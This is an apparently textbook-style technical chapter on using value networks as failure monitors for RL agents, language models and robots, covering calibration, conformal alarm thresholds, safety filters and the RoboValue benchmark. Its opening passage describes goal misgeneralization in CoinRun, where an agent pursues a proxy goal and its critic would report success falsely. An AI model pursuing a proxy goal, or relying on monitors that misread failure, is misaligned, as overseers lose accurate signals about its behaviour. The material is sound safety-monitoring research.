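A value estimate can stay high while the agent is failing, even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this in the platform game CoinRun, where the agent gets 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from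 a mis-stated reward, because the reward was exactly what the designers intended.

They then examined the critic, the value network that had guided the agent's training. They compared its outputs with and without a visible coin, using 950 images from different stages of the levels. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. A monitor based on this critic would have reported success when the agent reached the end of a level without the coin.

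The critic and the policy had also learned different substitutes for the coin. In levels where the agent could pass through the end wall, the critic gave its highest values just in front of the wall, but the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. The critic's values therefore matched neither the real goal nor the one the agent was pursuing.

Engineers can apply the comparison with and without the coin to other value networks as a simple test, removing whatever makes the task a success and checking whether the value falls. The remedy is to vary the situation during training so that the substitute no longer predicts the reward. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

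Adding a little variety to the training data does not always stop a network from relying on a coincidence. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where the cheese was always in or near the top right corner, and the agent kept relying on that location until the cheese could appear in a fairly large area. Designers also have to guess which coincidences the network might rely on. The maze tests measured the agent's behaviour, but a critic can learn a different substitute for the goal, so it needs its own test.

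### Value networks in language models

A value network is unusually easy to check when the policy is a language model. A model solving a mathematics problem gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct, so with γ = 1, the value of a partial solution is the probability that the model will complete it correctly. The state is just the text so far, so states that look the same have no hidden differences. Researchers can also restart the model from any point as often as they like, which is rarely possible with a robot.

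In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested the value network in PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm that also trained the CoinRun agent, against sampled outcomes. They used a 7-billion-parameter model's partial solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. They sampled 256 completions from each step and used the share of correct ones as the true value. The standard error of this share is at most about 0.03.

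Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the value network often gave high values to steps from which the model almost never succeeded, and low values to promising ones. Its predictions were within 0.05 of the measured value for a small share of steps early in training and for 65% later on. When the network scored five possible next steps from the same point, it gave the highest value to the best one hardly more often than chance for most of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. The researchers suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the network can rely on memory, while later steps are more varied.

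Explained variance, a standard quality measure, had not revealed these problems. It is the share of the variation in returns that the predictions account for, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9 across their tasks, which usually indicates a well-trained network. But a network can score highly just by telling easy problems from hard ones. Suppose the model solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A network that outputs the matching success rate, 0.95 or 0.05, throughout each solution has an explained variance of 0.81, even though its output never changes when a solution goes wrong.

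VinePPO estimates values from a few sampled completions, nine by default, instead of using a value network. These estimates were within 0.05 of the measured value for 70% to 90% of steps and usually identified the best of the five next steps. The accuracy is probably this high partly because many steps have values near 0 or 1. If the true value is 0.5, an estimate from nine samples can't be within 0.05 of it, because the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9.

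Sampling made each round of training up to twice as slow for the larger model and up to five times as slow for a smaller one with 1.1 billion parameters. Training still reached PPO's best accuracy sooner, because each round was more effective. A monitor would have to do this extra sampling on every problem without that benefit. Small samples also leave a lot of doubt about apparently hopeless states. A model with a 28% chance of success would still fail nine times in a row about 5% of the time. Even a value of exactly 0 would only mean that this model cannot finish the solution, and another model might be able to.

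Several later papers look for early signs of failure in the model's text and confidence instead of using a value network. *Stop Before You Fail* (2025) found that some expressions in a model's reasoning are associated with wrong answers. Confidence rose faster and faster on problems the model went on to solve, but on problems it failed to solve, confidence levelled off while the model was still uncertain.

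Many errors start early enough for a warning to be useful. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) labelled each segment of a solution as valid or invalid and recorded every change from valid to invalid. More than 85% of these changes came in the first 30% of the solution. However, an invalid step does not necessarily make the state irrecoverable, because the model may later correct the mistake. The labels also came from an oracle, so the result does not show whether a monitor could detect errors when they begin.

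How early a warning can come may depend on the type of failure. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) distinguishes committed failures, where the model settles on a wrong approach early, from persistent uncertainty, where it never settles on one. It proposes that in committed failures, the uncertainty in the model's word choices is most informative near the start. With persistent uncertainty, the complete text is needed to tell failed solutions from successful ones, which is too late for a warning.

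Most of the models tested in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) kept attempting problems they couldn't solve, even when the instructions encouraged them to say they didn't know. Two large models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V3.2, gave up more often with those instructions. Without them, only DeepSeek-V3.2 expressed any self-doubt, in less than 1% of cases.

These studies concern reasoning problems, where a wrong answer mostly wastes time. An agent that edits files or sends messages can make changes it cannot undo, so a late warning does more harm. The VinePPO comparison is still the most direct evidence on value networks here, but it covers only short mathematical solutions by small models. It gives little reason to expect a value network trained in the usual way to detect the step at which a longer task went wrong.

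## Setting the threshold and testing the monitor

Engineers can restart a simulated robot from any point, just as researchers can restart a language model. When a monitor flags a state, an engineer can save it, run the robot from there many times and count the recoveries. The saved state has to include everything that affects what happens next, such as speeds and contact forces as well as positions. The runs also have to vary, because if neither the simulator nor the policy involves chance, every run from the same state will be identical.

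### Restarting from a flagged state

A single recovery proves that the simulated state is not a dead-end. Failures never prove that it is one. If a policy fails in all of n independent attempts, the upper limit on its success rate, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

because a policy with a higher success rate would have less than a 5% chance of failing every time. For 100 attempts the limit is about 3%. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 attempts, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995.

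The limit applies only to the policy that made the attempts. An engineer should therefore test several policies, including the best recovery policy available and, if there is time, one trained to escape from that state. If five policies each fail 100 times, a limit that holds for all five at once is about 4.5%, but a sixth policy might still recover every time.

The engineer also has to decide in advance what the alarm is meant to detect. Suppose the task policy recovers from a flagged state in 10 of 100 attempts and the best recovery policy recovers in 90. The alarm was right if the monitor is meant to predict failures of the task policy, but wrong if it is meant to detect irrecoverable states. The test should also restart from states the monitor did not flag, since restarting only from flagged ones can't show whether it missed any dangerous states.

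### Do the probabilities come true?

The first check is calibration. If a monitor gives each state in a set a 20% chance of recovery, the agent should recover from about a fifth of them. One attempt from each of 200 such states estimates the recovery rate with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Engineers sort the predictions into bins and compare the average prediction in each bin with the actual recovery rate. The average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, is the expected calibration error (ECE).

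A useless monitor can pass this check. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, point out that a predictor is perfectly calibrated if it always outputs the average success rate. They use the Brier score instead, which is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. It splits into two parts:

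Brier score = average of (f − η)² + average of η(1 − η)

Here f is the prediction and η is the actual success rate among cases with that prediction. The term (f − η)² measures miscalibration, while η(1 − η) is small only if the predictions separate successes from failures.

Suppose half of a robot's runs have an 80% chance of success and the other half have a 20% chance. A monitor that always outputs 0.5 has no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.25. A monitor that outputs 0.9 for the better half and 0.1 for the worse half is overconfident, with an ECE of 0.1, but it has a lower Brier score of 0.17 and is far more useful.

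Francis-Meretzki and colleagues show that the best possible prediction under this score, at any point in a run, is the policy's own value function for a reward of 1 on success and γ = 1. Methods for learning values can therefore also be used for calibration. They tested such methods on vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Predictors trained with temporal-difference updates, which move each prediction towards the next one, had lower Brier scores than predictors trained directly on the final outcome. This held for every combination of model and benchmark when the scores were averaged over 21 random divisions of the tasks.

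Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also explain why a policy's uncertainty about its next action can't replace data on outcomes. If human demonstrators opened and closed an empty gripper at random, a policy that imitates them will be uncertain about whether to open or close the gripper even when the task is certain to succeed.

*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) studies a critic that predicts a language model's chance of success before the model starts on a question, and shows how much the critic's calibration can depend on training. Without a warm-up phase, the critic output about 0.5 for every question and had an ECE of 0.238. After a warm-up on curated data, the ECE fell to 0.043 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.059 for a 3-billion-parameter one. The critic had also learned to tell questions apart, which a low ECE alone would not show, because always predicting the true average success rate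 would give an ECE of zero. Among the tenth of questions that the critic rated highest, the larger model succeeded on 92% and the smaller one on 83%.

Engineers can also correct a badly calibrated estimate after training. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) did this for process reward models, which score the steps of a language model's solution. They restarted the language model many times from partial solutions and found that the scores tended to overstate its chance of reaching the right answer. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that rescales all scores by the same formula, was not enough to correct this.

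They replaced the scoring network's last layer with one that outputs several quantiles of the success rate. To learn the 10% quantile, the training penalises an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. The true success rate should therefore fall below this output in only about one case in ten, so a monitor could use it as a cautious estimate of the chance of recovery.

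A formula that uses only the score can't separate states that have the same score. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this point about value functions in general. For the two hazards that look the same to a robot, recalibration could replace the shared estimate of 0.90 with a better average, but both would still have the same score.

### Detections, false alarms and lead time

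The next two checks are the detection rate (the share of failed runs with an alarm before the failure) and the false-alarm rate (the share of successful runs with an alarm). Both should count whole runs, because per-step rates can look deceptively low. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of steps at random, about 63% of successful 100-step runs will have at least one false alarm.

Many robotics papers report detection time, measured from the start of the run to the alarm, rather than lead time. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) averages detection time over detected failures only, and warns that a detector can do well on this measure by flagging very few runs or by flagging every run immediately.

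*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combines speed and accuracy in one score. Each detected failure scores 1 minus the fraction of the maximum run length that had passed when it was detected, and each successful run without an alarm scores 1. These scores are averaged separately for failed and successful runs, and the final score is the mean of the two averages. A monitor that flags every run at the first step gets 0.5, as does one that is always right but flags failures only at the last step.

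Neither detection time nor lead time shows whether the alarm left enough time to act. In a simulator, an engineer can check this by restarting a failed run from earlier states to find the last one from which the recovery policy usually succeeds. Suppose the failure comes at step 200 and the last such state is at step 150. An alarm at step 170 has a lead time of 30 steps but is 20 steps too late.

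Finally, engineers repeat the earlier checks in a changed environment, such as one with a heavier load, worn motors or dimmer light. Each change needs its own results, since an average can hide a condition in which the monitor fails completely. In the study by Park and colleagues, the scores were more overoptimistic on hard competition problems unlike the training data, where a warning would have been most useful, than on familiar ones.

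### A threshold from costs

If the monitor outputs a calibrated probability of failure, the threshold depends on the penalties for failing and aborting. Suppose a failure has a penalty of 100, and an abort has a penalty of 5 and is certain to prevent the failure. If the robot continues with a failure probability of p, its expected penalty is 100p, so it should abort when 100p is more than 5, or p is above 5%.

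But aborts don't always work. If q is the chance that an abort prevents a failure that would otherwise happen, an abort saves 100pq on average, and the robot should abort when this is more than 5. The table shows the rule applied to four states.

| State | p | q | Expected saving | Abort? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 0.04 | 1 | 4 | No |
| Close to a slope | 0.10 | 0.9 | 9 | Yes |
| Starting to slide | 0.60 | 0.3 | 18 | Yes |
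| Almost out of control | 0.99 | 0.02 | 2 | No |

The last state is the most dangerous, but aborting there does almost nothing unless it also reduces the damage, for example by switching off a motor or warning people nearby. A monitor that detects only dead-ends therefore helps little in deciding when to abort, however accurate it is.

The rule compares aborting now with never aborting. If the robot can take another step and still abort just as safely, waiting may be better because the next observation could show whether it needs to abort. The rule also depends on accurate probabilities near the threshold. If states with an estimated 4% chance of failure actually lead to failure 8% of the time, the robot will continue when it should abort. A discounted value, like that of the reset policy in *Leave no Trace*, isn't a probability, so a 5% threshold would not have the same meaning.

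The consequences of failures and false alarms vary widely between applications. Römer and colleagues contrast surgical assistance, where an early warning may justify more false alarms, with a warehouse, where misplacing an object is often harmless but a person has to check every alarm.

### A threshold from successful runs

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from the monitor's scores on past runs. The scores don't have to be probabilities. It needs only successful runs, and the designer chooses the false-alarm rate. For a target of 5% and 99 successful runs, the procedure is as follows:

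1. Compute an alarm score at every step of each run, where a higher score means more danger. With a value function for the chance of success, the score could be 1 − V.
2. Record the highest score in each run.
3. Sort the 99 peaks and use the 95th smallest as the threshold.

This works because a new successful run brings the total to 100, and if all 100 come from the same source, the new run's peak is equally likely to have any rank. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the five highest, which has a probability of 5%. Because the procedure uses each run's peak, this is the probability of at least one false alarm during the entire run.

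For n runs and a target δ, the threshold is the peak in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, when the peaks are sorted from lowest to highest. A target of 5% requires at least 19 runs, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the highest peak. A target of 1% requires at least 99 runs.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineer might have collected. With a single set, the long-run false-alarm rate has a 90% chance of being between about 2% and 9%. To make its results depend less on which runs set the threshold, *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) divides its successful runs in half at random 32 times, sets a threshold on one half each time and averages the results.

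The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the monitor detects failures. A monitor that outputs random numbers would satisfy it, and would detect about 5% of failures if failed runs were as long as successful ones. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) calibrates on recorded error states instead. Its monitor warns when the robot's state is close enough to one of them, and conformal prediction determines how close. This guarantee limits the share of new error states that the monitor misses, but not the number of false alarms. The method uses the same error states for detection and calibration, which helps when there are only a few.

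Conformal prediction can also correct a learned safety value. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a value that is positive when the system can stay out of failure. Since the network makes errors, the method counts a state as safe only if its value exceeds a margin. The designer chooses a confidence level and an acceptable error rate. If that rate is 1%, then with the chosen confidence, at most 1% of the states above the margin are unsafe.

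A learned recovery policy may also do worse than its value function predicts. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) therefore uses conformal prediction to decide when to switch to the learned safe policy, and derives the guarantee for the two controllers together.

### When new runs differ from the old ones

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new runs is equally likely. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists several things that break this assumption on real robots: correlations over time, changes in the surroundings or the operator's behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors. A new task also breaks it. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that robot monitors are usually tested on unseen tasks with thresholds set on familiar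 ones, because no runs of the new tasks are available for calibration. Updating the policy breaks the assumption too, because the old runs no longer show how the robot behaves.

Römer and colleagues' results give an idea of how large the error can be. Their monitor, FIPER, scores how unfamiliar the camera images are and how uncertain the planned actions are, and it raises an alarm when both scores are high. The calibration works in the same way, although neither score is a value estimate. They averaged their results over false-alarm targets from 1% to 10%, so the average target was 5.5%. With a constant threshold, FIPER raised a false alarm in 13% of successful runs across five tasks, even though requiring both scores to be high should have pushed the rate below the target.

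Römer and colleagues attribute the excess to test runs with changed objects or starting positions. They also suspect two features of their set-up. First, they trained the unfamiliarity detector on the same successful runs that they used to set the thresholds. A detector usually gives lower scores to runs it was trained on, so these thresholds were probably too low. Second, they had only ten calibration runs for each of the two real-world tasks, and with ten runs the formula gives no usable threshold for any target below 1/11, or about 9%.

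One response is to adjust the threshold while the system is running. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) compares the learned safety value before each step with the value after the next observation, and adapts the threshold for switching to the safe policy. The method took fewer unsafe actions than methods with fixed thresholds, without switching excessively. However, its guarantee only limits the average rate of actions that the learned value function classifies as unsafe. If the function wrongly classifies an icy ramp as safe, driving onto it doesn't count against the limit.

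### How many alarms are right

When failures are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make many of the alarms false. In the sepsis study by Fatemi and colleagues, the test set had 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived. At 48 hours before the end of the record, 2.7% of the nonsurvivors and 0.2% of the survivors had a red flag, meaning both value networks had crossed their thresholds. If these rates applied to all the patients, there would be about 8 correct alarms and 5 false ones.

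Suppose another hospital has the same detection and false-alarm rates, but only 1% of its patients die. Among 100,000 patients, the monitor would flag 27 of the 1,000 who die and 198 of the 99,000 who survive, so only about one alarm in eight would be correct. The table repeats the calculation for other flags and times.

| Flag | Deaths flagged | Survivors flagged | Alarms right at 9.6% mortality | Alarms right at 1% mortality |
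|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, 48 hours before the end | 2.7% | 0.2% | 59% | 12% |
| Red or yellow, 48 hours | 12.4% | 1.7% | 44% | 7% |
| Red, 4 hours | 22.0% | 0.3% | 89% | 43% |
| Red or yellow, 4 hours | 39.6% | 1.8% | 70% | 18% |

These figures are illustrative because they treat the published rates as shares of all patients. The study calculated each rate only for patients whose records were long enough, and a hospital wouldn't know in advance when a record would end. The published rates are also rounded, so 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, and "one in eight" could be anything from about one in six to one in ten. "Right" here means only that the patient died, whether or not anything could have saved them.

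The published rates may also be too favourable. Fatemi and colleagues chose their thresholds from what the appendix describes as histograms of the test patients' data, then reported the flag rates for the same patients. A fairer test would set the thresholds on different patients.

The appendix also shows that the second network helped more at 4 hours than at 48 hours. At 48 hours, the network that estimates the risk of death alone would have flagged 5.4% of nonsurvivors and 0.4% of survivors. Requiring both networks to agree halved these rates, so the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 59%. At 4 hours, the second network lowered detection from 26.4% to 22.0% and false alarms from 0.5% to 0.3%.

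### Fixed, time-varying and persistent alarms

A fixed threshold works badly when the score changes over the course of a normal run. Suppose that a robot starts from F, 40 steps from the goal, with γ = 0.95 and an alarm score of 1 − V. The score starts at 0.87 and falls as the robot gets closer, so a fixed threshold has to be above 0.87 to avoid a false alarm at the start. Five steps from the goal, the normal score is 0.23. If the robot then slips into a state with a value of 0.30, its score jumps to 0.70, which is still too low to set off the alarm. A threshold that falls over time would detect the slip. (With γ = 1, the normal score would be 0 throughout and a fixed threshold would do.)

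*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, and Römer and colleagues all use a conformal band to set the threshold. In outline, the method averages the scores at each step over one group of successful runs, then uses a separate group to measure how far scores rise above that average over a whole run. It sets the limit far enough above the average that the chosen share of runs stays below it throughout.

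A simpler method sets a separate threshold for each step from the scores at that step. This stepwise threshold is more sensitive, but it doesn't guarantee a false-alarm rate for the whole run, since each step is another chance for a false alarm. The table shows how FIPER performed with each type of threshold. The last two columns use the earlier penalties of 100 for a missed failure and 5 for an abort, and assume that every abort after a correct alarm prevents the failure.

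| Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms | Mean detection time, as share of longest run | Cost per 1,000 runs if 10% fail | Cost per 1,000 runs if 1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | 13% | 0.45 | 4,980 | 1,083 |
| Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 | 3,880 | 1,108 |
| Stepwise | 91% | 35% | 0.30 | 2,930 | 1,868 |
| No monitor | 0% | 0% | – | 10,000 | 1,000 |

When one run in ten fails, the stepwise threshold leads to the smallest losses despite its many false alarms. When one in a hundred fails, the ranking reverses, and every version of the monitor leads to larger losses than having no monitor. The two conformal thresholds raise fewer false alarms, but they miss more failures and react later. Römer and colleagues consider them better suited to detecting failures than to predicting them, and prefer the stepwise threshold for early prediction.

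Thresholds that change over time rely on successful runs following a similar timetable. If a robot needs two attempts to grasp an object, the rest of the run is late, and normal scores can look abnormal for their time step. Römer and colleagues therefore recommend a constant threshold for tasks whose parts can be done in several orders. There may also be too few long calibration runs to set a threshold for the final steps.

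Persistence rules filter out brief errors by raising an alarm only if the score stays high for several steps. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of steps at random, requiring three flagged steps in a row lowers the share of successful 100-step runs with a false alarm from 63% to about 0.01%, but it also delays correct alarms by two steps. Real errors are rarely this independent. If a value network's estimate is wrong for a shiny patch of floor, it will stay wrong while the robot stands there, so a persistence rule won't prevent the false alarm.

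Römer and colleagues apply persistence by summing the scores over a sliding window of recent steps. With stepwise thresholds and no window, the monitors they tested raised false alarms in most successful runs. The window prevented many of these and delayed detection only slightly. Summing all the scores since the start of the run also improved accuracy, but mainly because failed runs last longer and so reach a higher total. The alarms therefore came late.

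In the sepsis data, counting only red flags that lasted more than eight hours would give about 92 correct alarms and 13 false ones, if we again treat the published rates as shares of all test patients. But a doctor who waited eight hours to act on a flag would lose those hours of treatment.

A persistence rule changes the false-alarm rate, so engineers have to apply it to the calibration runs before they set the threshold. They also have to compare the rule's window with the time available for recovery. If a robot can recover only within five steps of the first sign of trouble, a rule that waits for ten high scores in a row will always raise the alarm too late.

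## Monitoring robots while they run

The time a robot has left to recover depends on its speed, motors and surroundings as well as its distance from danger. One family of value estimates accounts for all of these by predicting how low a physical measurement, such as the distance to a wall, will get. A second family uses camera images to estimate how far a task has progressed. Both give a new number at every step, so an engineer can watch them while the robot works.

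### Safety values built from a margin

Suppose a vehicle is 8 m from a wall and driving towards it at 10 m/s. Its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s², so it needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. Its margin, ℓ(s), is the distance to the wall, which is 8. The safety value is the lowest margin that the vehicle will reach if it does the best it can from now on:

V(s) = max over π of the lowest ℓ that the vehicle will ever reach

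Here that is 8 − 10 = −2. A negative value means a collision is already unavoidable, even though the vehicle hasn't touched anything. At 2 m/s in the same place, the vehicle would need only 0.4 m to stop, so its value would be 8 − 0.4 = 7.6. Engineers call this approach Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, after the equation the value satisfies in continuous time. FISOR, the method for recorded data described earlier, uses the same idea with the sign reversed.

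Because the value is in metres, dividing it by the vehicle's speed gives the time left to act. At 12 m from the wall and 10 m/s, the value is 2, and the vehicle covers those 2 m in 0.2 seconds. After that it can no longer avoid the wall, even though it is still 10 m away. The value is accurate only if its assumptions about the brakes are. On a wet road where the vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s², stopping takes 12.5 m, so the value at 12 m is −0.5. A cautious designer would compute the value for the worst road the vehicle might meet.

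The value also has a step-by-step form:

V(s) = min[ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′) ]

Hans and colleagues used nearly the same rule for their backup policy, with rewards in place of margins. A computer can solve the equation on a grid of states if the state has few variables. With 100 points per variable, the grid has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six, so most robots require a learned approximation.

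Learning from this equation is difficult because it can have many solutions. If the vehicle is parked 5 m from the wall and stays there, the equation becomes V = min[5, V], which holds for any V up to 5. An estimate that starts too low may therefore never rise. Fisac and colleagues solved this problem in 2019, in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, by adding a discount factor:

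V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min[ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′) ]

For the parked vehicle, the only solution is now V = 5. However, discounting gives the present margin some weight even when a smaller margin is certain to follow, so the discounted value is never below the true value and may be well above it. If the first vehicle makes ten decisions a second, its value is −1.3 with γ = 0.99 but +2.8 with γ = 0.9, and the positive value would wrongly class it as safe. Raising γ towards 1 during training reduces this error.

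A safety critic learns from a signal that changes only when the agent fails. A margin changes at every step, so the network can learn from near misses as well as crashes, but someone has to define a margin that measures the danger.

### Learned safety filters

*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* also uses a margin but keeps the usual sum of rewards, so standard learning algorithms work without changes. Outside the hazard, the agent gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, which increases with its distance from the hazard. If it enters the hazard at time t, it gets a penalty of

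1 / (γᵗ(1 − γ))

The penalty grows with t to cancel the effect of discounting. Suppose γ = 0.99 and an agent is bound to hit the hazard after 100 steps, collecting the full reward of 1 at each step until then. The discounted rewards add up to about 63. Discounting would shrink a fixed penalty of 100 to about 37, leaving a positive value of about 27 even though the agent is bound to hit the hazard. The growing penalty is still 100 after discounting, so the value is about −37.

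When the values are exact, they are negative for every irrecoverable state and positive for every safe state. The filter lets the task policy act as long as the Q-value of its proposed action is above a threshold, and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. In theory the threshold should be 0, but the proof doesn't cover learned values. These contain errors, so engineers have to tune the threshold.

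On the double integrator, the learned safe region at a threshold of 0 lay entirely inside the true one. A harder test used a simulated car moving at a constant 1.2 m/s, with a circular obstacle on the shortest path to its goal. The table gives averages over ten runs with different random seeds.

| Method | Return | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 46.4 | 1.7% |
| Risk-sensitive policy optimisation | 13.4 | 85.5% |
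| Lagrangian relaxation | 2.8 | 100% |
| Task reward with a large penalty | −2.1 | 100% |
| Learned filter | 7.1 | 100% |

The filter earned the highest return of the methods with no violations, but still far less than the unsafe task policy. Its threshold, chosen by a search over settings, was 67.38. With γ = 0.99, no value could exceed 100, so a threshold this high would rule out many states from which the car could easily have steered away. The filter also protected policies it had not trained with. Three of them, including one that moved at random, stayed safe in every episode, and a fourth stayed safe in 98.8% of episodes.

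The researchers then tested the filter on a real silicone limb that bends when electric current heats metal coils inside it. The coils have no active cooling, so the limb can keep bending after the current stops. The filter had to keep the bend within 30 degrees while the limb received a fixed sequence of commands meant to trace a diamond. It succeeded, but only with a threshold of 90. The simulator used for training had a typical error of about 15 degrees, half the permitted range, so the value function needed a wide safety margin. The penalty also depends on time, which the network's inputs did not include, so the network could learn only an average over early and late failures.

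A margin is easy to define for avoiding a wall, but harder for keeping a bag's contents from spilling. In 2025, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy addressed such cases with a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers and predicts how each action will change them. They trained a classifier to recognise failures from these numbers, used its output as the margin, and learned the safety value from runs that the world model generated.

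In situations missing from its training data, a world model may predict that the robot will be safe when it would fail. Seo and colleagues extended the method in the same year by also treating situations as failures when the model is too uncertain about them. This suits a filter, which should usually avoid both dangerous and unfamiliar situations, but a low value can then mean either one.

### Reading progress from camera images

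Many household and factory tasks have no obvious margin. A robot can fold a shirt badly without any two objects getting too close. The alternative is to train a network that takes camera images and the task instruction and estimates how much work remains.

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, did this for π\*0.6, a vision-language-action policy that it presented in November 2025. Its value network learns from a reward of −1 for every step until success and a large penalty if the attempt fails. When success is almost certain, the value is close to minus the number of steps left, so it should rise by about 1 per step. If the robot drops a cup and the value falls from −120 to −180, one interpretation is that the mistake has added 60 steps to the task.

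If the penalty for failure were 1,000, a rise of 6 percentage points in the risk of failure would also lower the value by 60. As with the distant state F and the dangerous state D, the value alone would not show whether the goal had become more distant or failure more likely. A separate estimate of the chance of success would again help.

A flat trace can also be a warning. If the value stays at −120 for 50 steps, the robot has made no progress, even though the value never dropped. A monitor should therefore look for sudden falls and also compare the change over a longer period with the expected rise.

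### Failure and recovery in RoboValue

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how well traces of this kind match what a robot is doing. The benchmark covers 35 tasks for two-armed robots, 15 in simulation and 20 in the real world, with 2,792 test trajectories. In some, the robot does the task correctly. In others, it makes an error and then carries on regardless, corrects it, or tries to correct it and fails. People marked when each error began and when the result of each recovery attempt became visible.

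The 24 entries combine different models and settings. Some models were built for robots, such as Flora, which grades how much of the task is complete, and Robo-Dopamine 2.0, which compares pairs of moments with the help of one demonstration. Others are general-purpose models such as GPT-6.1 Sol, which was prompted with the images so far to estimate progress as a percentage. These outputs are therefore "values" only in a loose sense. RynnValue, which predicts the time remaining, comes closest to a policy's value function.

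Liu and colleagues also scored several artificial traces, which show how hard each test is to pass. One consists of random numbers, one never changes, and one rises steadily over time. The two progress rows in the table give rank correlations, where 1 means a perfect order.

| Test | GPT-6.1 Sol | Flora | Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (8B) | Random | Constant | Steady rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful run scored above failed run | 90% | 90% | 86% | 52% | 0% | 51% |
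| Progress in correct order | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Same, played forwards then backwards | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Error in locating failure onset | 29.7% | 25.5% | 28.4% | 32.2% | 72.4% | 72.4% |
| Recovery judgments correct | 32.5% | 26.5% | 38.8% | 16.8% | 0% | 0% |

The first row compares the average value over the last 2% of each run, when the outcome is usually visible. A score of 90% is good, but it shows only that the values can identify a failure after it has happened, too late for a warning. The constant trace scores 0% because ties count as wrong.

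A model can pass the second test without looking at the robot by simply raising its estimate over time, since progress and time normally increase together. Playing the recording forwards and then backwards reveals this shortcut. TOPReward-32B, which estimates progress from how likely a language model is to confirm that the task is complete, dropped from 0.94 to 0.25 on the reversed recordings because its values tended to keep rising while the robot appeared to undo its work. GPT-6.1 Sol did well, perhaps because it was prompted to lower its estimate if completed work was undone.

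#### When did the error begin?

To locate a mistake, the benchmark finds the largest fall in the trace, ignoring small reversals, and takes the peak before that fall as the onset. The error is the distance between this estimate and the true onset, divided by the length of the run. GPT-6.1 Sol's error averaged 29.7%, or about 18 seconds in a one-minute run. Random values did only slightly worse, at 32.2%.

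Always guessing the midpoint of the run would have given an average error of 22.4%, lower than that of any of the 24 entries, the best of which, Flora, had an error of 25.5%. The 22.4% follows from the average error of a constant trace, which is 72.4%. Because a constant trace never falls, the benchmark gives it the largest possible error, the distance from the true onset to the farther end of the run. That distance is always half the run plus the distance from the onset to the midpoint, so subtracting 50% leaves the average error of the midpoint guess.

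Part of the problem is the reliance on the largest fall. In one example, the values of a model called RoboFAC fell close to the true onset, but a larger fall had occurred earlier, while the robot was working normally. This led to an error of 45% in the estimated onset. A monitor that responded to every large fall would have caught the robot's mistake in this run, but only after a false alarm.

The recovery test gives more direct evidence about missed errors because it checks whether the value falls overall over the period when the error happens. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the value fell in 54% to 66% of cases, depending on the type of run. An alarm that relied on this fall would miss the other 34% to 46% of errors.

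#### Rebounds after failed recoveries

The recovery test compares runs that begin with the same kind of error but end differently. A model gets credit for a run only if its value estimate moves in the expected direction at every stage. The last column shows the score from guessing the direction by coin toss at each stage.

| What happens after the error | Expected value | GPT-6.1 Sol | Flora | Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (8B) | Coin toss |
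|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot carries on without correcting it | Falls, then does not rise | 23.4% | 17.1% | 27.5% | 25% |
| The robot corrects it | Falls, rises, keeps rising | 42.7% | 36.2% | 50.3% | 12.5% |
| The robot tries to correct it and fails | Falls, rises, falls again | 31.5% | 26.2% | 38.4% | 12.5% |

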